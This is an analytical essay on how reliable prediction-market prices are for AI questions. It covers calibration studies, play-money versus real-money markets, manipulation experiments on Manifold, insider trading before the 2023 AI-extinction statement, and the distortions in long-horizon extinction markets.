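Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured the same effect on Kalshi and Polymarket with a slope that is 1 when prices are calibrated and higher when they are too close to 50%. On Polymarket, the slope averaged 1.45 for politics and 1.06 for both sports and crypto. On Kalshi, a political price of 70% a week before resolution corresponded to a chance of about 83%. Kalshi's average slope across subjects rose from 0.99 in the last hour before resolution to 1.32 more than a month ahead. Le did not analyze the "Other" group, which made up 42.5% of Polymarket's questions and included technology launches, celebrity events and memes.

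The closest figures for AI are those for the Tech category in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026). On average, Tech bets priced under 10 cents lost money and those at 90 cents or more made money, so long shots were overpriced there as well. The pattern was clearer when each question was weighted equally than when each dollar was. In sports, bets under 10 cents made money, which contradicts the thesis's finding that the bias appears in every subject.

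Measures of accuracy disagree more sharply for the 2024 US election. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites a count of how often each site's forecasts pointed the right way, with 93% for PredictIt, a small exchange that limits each trader's stake, and 67% for Polymarket. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, found the reverse order using daily Brier scores for the national race, where lower is better. PredictIt scored 0.219, while the markets without such limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185. But the national race is a single event, and because Trump won, any market that gave him the highest probability every day got the best score.

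Polymarket claims its prices were right 90.4% of the time a month before resolution, counting a price as right if it was on the correct side of 50%. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) point out in *Whether Is Not When* that 74% of Polymarket's yes-or-no questions resolve NO, so always answering NO would be right about three-quarters of the time. They looked at 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that did happen. One day before the first public report, prices were right for only 56% of them, compared with all 51 central-bank decisions in the study, whose dates were public.

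Much of the trouble was with timing. A week before the US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, traders gave a 75% chance of a strike by the end of the year but only 20% by the end of February. Fan and colleagues combined the prices for different deadlines into a single forecast of the date, and found that only about an eighth of the information in those prices concerned when an event would happen, while the rest concerned whether it would happen at all.

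Manifold's series on AGI by year has the same structure. In February 2025 it gave a 14% chance of AGI before 2026 and a 57% chance before 2029, which implied that if AGI came before 2029, there was about a one in four chance it would come before 2026. If AI questions behave like geopolitical ones, which nobody has tested, that one in four figure is much less reliable than the 57%.

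## What distorts the price: play money, few traders, self-selection and questions that cannot pay

### Play money

A trader who corrects a wrong price on Manifold wins mana, the site's play money, which buys little or nothing elsewhere. New users get some for free, so losing it matters little. Many economists think people forecast carelessly when they have nothing of value to lose. If so, errors should last longer on Manifold than on Polymarket or Kalshi, where traders bet real money.

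The best-known test found play-money and real-money markets about equally accurate. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared a real-money exchange, TradeSports, with a play-money one, NewsFutures, on 208 American football games in the fall of 2003. It used the last price before noon on game day. TradeSports's favorites had an average price of 65.1% and won 65.9% of their games, while those on NewsFutures averaged 65.6% and won 66.8%. Both exchanges had a Brier score of about 0.22.

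Servan-Schreiber and colleagues guessed that two effects had canceled out. Real money gives people more reason to do research, but someone who bets a lot of it may have inherited it. On a play-money exchange, people build up large balances by forecasting well, so the largest bets tend to come from those with good records.

Football is a favorable case for play money, though, because information about the teams is widely available and bets are settled within a day. In *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets*, Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) found real-money exchanges significantly more accurate on events outside sports, which are closer to questions about AI. Hypermind (2026), which runs a play-money exchange, reported that its forecasts were about as accurate as those of Polymarket and Kalshi, but it has an obvious interest in that result.

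Real money doesn't always prevent errors either. In the summer of 2023, traders on Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi all at some point gave at least a 40% chance that a material called LK-99 would prove to be a room-temperature superconductor, but it wasn't one. Scott Alexander argued in *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) that the prices had followed media excitement, since the best physicists he knew had doubted the claim from the start. On Manifold, people with strong forecasting records placed the biggest bets on NO, but they didn't bet enough to correct the price. The biggest bets on YES came from people without such records.

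Play-money wealth also becomes a poor measure of skill when users can borrow, because borrowed mana moves prices just as much as mana earned by being right. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* describes a user who noticed that prices rarely get close to 100%, even for sure things. He borrowed heavily from other users and from Manifold itself, then lost the mana betting on Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and the Canadian Conservatives. To escape his debts, he tried to get the Canadian election question resolved the wrong way and quickly repay his lenders. The transfers were soon reversed, which left him about 5 million mana in debt.

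Manifold has since limited borrowing. Under its *New financial system* (2026), users can borrow up to 100% of their net worth in total and up to 5% of their net worth on any one question. Subscribers to the more expensive plans can apparently borrow two or three times their net worth.

### Questions with few traders

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi tested how well Manifold's traders correct a price that has moved for no reason. They randomly assigned 817 yes-or-no questions to three groups. In one group they bet on YES until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in another they bet NO until it fell by 5, and they left the third alone. No bet cost more than 200 mana, then worth $2.

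If traders had fully corrected these bets, the 10-point gap between the YES and NO groups would have closed. It was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Some kinds of question recovered faster than others:

| Questions | Share of the gap closed in a week | Same share for the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Traded in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
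| With at least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |

The difference for recent trading is the most reliable of the three, and the one for Metaculus could more easily be due to chance. Having many traders helped less than one might expect. Even among the quarter of questions with the most traders, which averaged 56 each, only 37% of the gap closed in a week.

Rasooly and Rozzi suggest why with simulations in which eleven traders had 100 mana each and beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%. When the researchers pushed the price up by 5 points, the traders reversed only about 40% of the push, because each had little mana and disliked risk. They reversed less when they treated the price itself as evidence, and none of it when they trusted the price completely. Prices may have recovered better on questions with a Metaculus forecast because traders had another number to go by.

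Many of the 817 questions were about AI, but all were due to resolve by the end of 2025. The experiment therefore left out the long-range questions about AGI and extinction, which Rasooly and Rozzi thought might be easier to manipulate.

A repeat of the experiment moved prices by 4 points on 110 sweepstakes questions while Manifold was offering cash prizes. Traders again corrected only part of the change. Among questions with a trade in the previous day, they reversed 43% of it when playing for cash, compared with 51% for mana. The cash sample was small, but it gives no sign that the lack of real money kept traders from correcting the errors.

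Scott Alexander had earlier tried a much larger push. With Austin Chen's permission, he spent 200 mana on a question about a scandal involving Chen and drove the probability from 4% to 95%. It was back at 4% within 40 minutes.

The two results are compatible. At 95%, the price was obviously absurd, and anyone who thought the scandal very unlikely could buy NO shares for 5% of their probable payout. When someone pushes a price from 50% to 55%, a trader who is sure it should be 50% can expect to gain at most about 11%, and few people are that sure. Alexander noted that a real manipulator might make several small bets and move the price only a few points.

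In March 2026 a LessWrong user warned writers, including Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, against citing prices that a single trader could easily move. One example was a Polymarket question Alexander had quoted on whether the AI company Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion. Moving the price from 90% to 75% would have cost $59, or about $370 by a more cautious count of the standing offers. Mowshowitz had cited prices on a possible Pentagon ban on Anthropic's Claude models, and a $1,000 trade would have moved the Polymarket price by about 20 points. A Manifold question in the LessWrong post had almost no trading between 9 and 15 March.

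Some readers replied that moving a price briefly costs less than keeping it there. One pointed to a Kalshi question on colonizing Mars, which $500 could push to 85%, and guessed that holding it there for more than a few hours would take millions. That argument works for large, obvious pushes, but Rasooly and Rozzi's bets were small enough to escape notice. A writer who treats a 5-point change as news about AI could be reporting one person's bet.

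### Who bets on AI

Most Manifold users in an informal survey cited by Rasooly and Rozzi said they belonged to the rationalist movement or were interested in it, and interest in effective altruism was also common. *Survey Results Pt. 4*, apparently from the same survey, includes Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone. Of about 150 respondents, 129 would take only the closed box and 13 would take both. Taking only the closed box is also the usual answer on LessWrong, while professional philosophers lean slightly toward taking both.

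Manifold users discussing the site's interest in AI attributed it to the many early users who came from LessWrong, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is active on Manifold. No survey of the people who bet on AI questions seems to exist, so nobody knows how their views differ from those of other users or of AI researchers.

People also choose which questions to bet on. *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* describes a play-money tournament with 999 participants, where the leaders favored questions that would resolve quickly so they could reinvest their winnings. If Manifold's best forecasters do the same, prices on AGI in the 2030s depend more on people who find the subject exciting or frightening.

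We can't tell from this whether the prices are too high or too low. People who have read about AI for years may know more than outsiders, but they may also share mistakes. An outsider who suspects a shared mistake can bet against it, but has to join Manifold and, for many AGI questions, wait years to be paid.

Some traders already know the answer. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was preparing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. On 20 May someone who knew about the statement opened three Manifold questions on whether a prominent new statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

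Traders without inside information quickly took the May question from 50% to 10%. Then a few people with connections in AI began buying YES. The Center asked the question's creator to delete it, and he sold his shares and forwarded the request to Manifold. Manifold replied that it had no policy of deleting questions to protect secrets. The creator tried to hide the question and some of its comments, which made other users more suspicious.

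The price still didn't reflect how much the insiders knew. Some of them agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep buying cheaply from people betting on NO. The comments were full of jokes, and some users concluded that there was no statement and people were buying YES for fun. One of Manifold's top traders was 95% sure that somebody had inside information but was unsure of the date. The day before publication, he put the chance for May at 55%, bet on NO and lost a lot of mana.

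The statement appeared on 30 May. Katja Grace, a writer on AI, had signed it and heard when it was due. She kept refreshing the Center's page until the statement became public, then traded, raising the price from 59% to 92%. The Center announced the statement on Twitter 24 minutes later.

Outsiders who followed the question could therefore learn, a week or more in advance, that a statement was probably coming. They could also have taken a price near 50% to mean that traders didn't know the answer, when some were nearly certain and were hiding it. One of the insiders said afterward that many AI questions on Manifold have heavy insider trading.

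The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said an early leak could have spoiled the launch because the press material wasn't ready. A commenter added that leaks make organizations more secretive, which would leave forecasters with less information next time.

### Extinction and distant dates

The insiders of 2023 expected to collect their winnings within days or weeks, but people who bet YES on human extinction can't collect, because they will be dead if they are right. They can profit only by selling their shares at a higher price beforehand. One such question, *Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100*, listed on Manifold's *Markets by James Dillard*, stood at 14% in the first half of 2026, with 814 traders.

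Betting on NO is hardly more attractive. At 14%, 86 mana buys NO shares that pay 100 mana if humanity survives, a gain of about 16%, or 0.2% a year over the 73 years to 2100. To earn 5% a year, a trader would have to buy them for less than 3 mana, which is possible only when the price of YES is above 97%. So even a trader who is certain that humanity will survive has almost no financial reason to bring the price down from 14%, or from 60%.

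Waiting affects nearer deadlines too. Suppose a trader wants to earn at least 5% a year and a question will take five years to resolve. A mana paid then is worth about δ = 0.78 mana to the trader today. If the trader thinks the chance of YES is p, a YES share is worth δp and a NO share is worth δ(1 − p). It makes sense to buy YES only when the price is below

δp

and NO only when it is above

1 − δ(1 − p).

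For a trader who puts the chance at 5%, those limits are about 4% and 26%. New questions usually open at 50%, so such traders would push the price down to 26% and stop, leaving it at about five times their own estimate.

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* explains that this makes unlikely events look too likely and likely events look too unlikely. *Prediction markets are somewhat overrated within EA* gives the extreme example of a Manifold question called "This market will resolve no" that stood at 5%.

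Manifold's main remedy has been to lend users part of their stakes. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* describes a rule under which Manifold lent users 1% of their remaining stake each day, interest-free, until the question resolved. That returned 6.8% of the stake in a week and about 97% in a year. A trader who bet NO on a question resolving in 2100 would soon have had most of the mana back, but would have had to wait until 2100 for any profit.

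The post argues that loans can't fully solve the problem because traders pay first and borrow later. In its example, a trader stakes 100 mana for a week on a fair coin flip and values mana 1% less for each day of delay. The bet is worth −6.8 mana to the trader without loans and −6.6 with them. The post proposes paying interest on bets instead.

*Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) replies that interest alone doesn't compensate good forecasters either, because they could win more on other questions. Loans at least limit how long a bet ties up their mana. A commenter there thought both sides exaggerated the importance of returns, and that people avoid distant questions mainly because they get no feedback for years and don't know whether Manifold will still exist.

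In January 2026, Manifold began paying 5% annual interest on users' positions, but it soon stopped, partly because some users were creating fake questions to collect the interest. It kept daily loans but capped total borrowing, so a loan on a question about 2100 can use up credit that a trader might want next week. Several traders said the new rules would push them toward short-term questions.

People who bet on an extinction question have little to gain on either side, so most are probably expressing an opinion rather than trying to profit. The price then resembles a poll in which people with more mana get more votes. One defender of these questions said that users answer in good faith and that the prices are close to the results of expert surveys. If so, the prices add little to the surveys. Metaculus users, by contrast, can forecast extinction without tying up any currency.

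It is hard to tell whether the 14% is too high or too low. The low return on NO should leave the price too high. But *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* argues that markets will underestimate events linked to extinction, since traders profit only if they survive. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* similarly argues that people who overestimate such a risk gradually lose money, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens.

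That post suggests betting on near misses instead, such as accidents in biotechnology or conventional wars involving nuclear powers. These events happen repeatedly and people survive them, so overly optimistic traders lose money as well as overly pessimistic ones.

A LessWrong user applied a similar idea to AI with a set of Manifold questions on disasters with different death tolls. In many other kinds of disaster, the number of events falls in a regular way as the death toll rises, so prices on smaller AI disasters might help estimate the chance of the largest ones. However, it was hard to define what counted as an AI disaster. When someone asked whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the virus, the user hadn't decided.

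Questions about smaller disasters can pay survivors, but they may still attract few traders. In one stored copy of its page, Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* had eight traders, and its prices implied a 78% chance of such a disaster by 2100. With so few traders, one person could have set most of those prices.

Another approach is to reward traders for agreeing with later experts. One Manifold question asks how high people in 2023 should have put the risk from AI, according to experts in 2100, if there are any. It is to resolve by a poll of philosophers, forecasters, AI professionals and perhaps superintelligences. In an undated copy, it had 17 traders and stood at 38%. Traders who survive can collect on a correct bet on either side, but they have to wait until 2100, and one user asked what should happen if the question's creator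 is dead by then.
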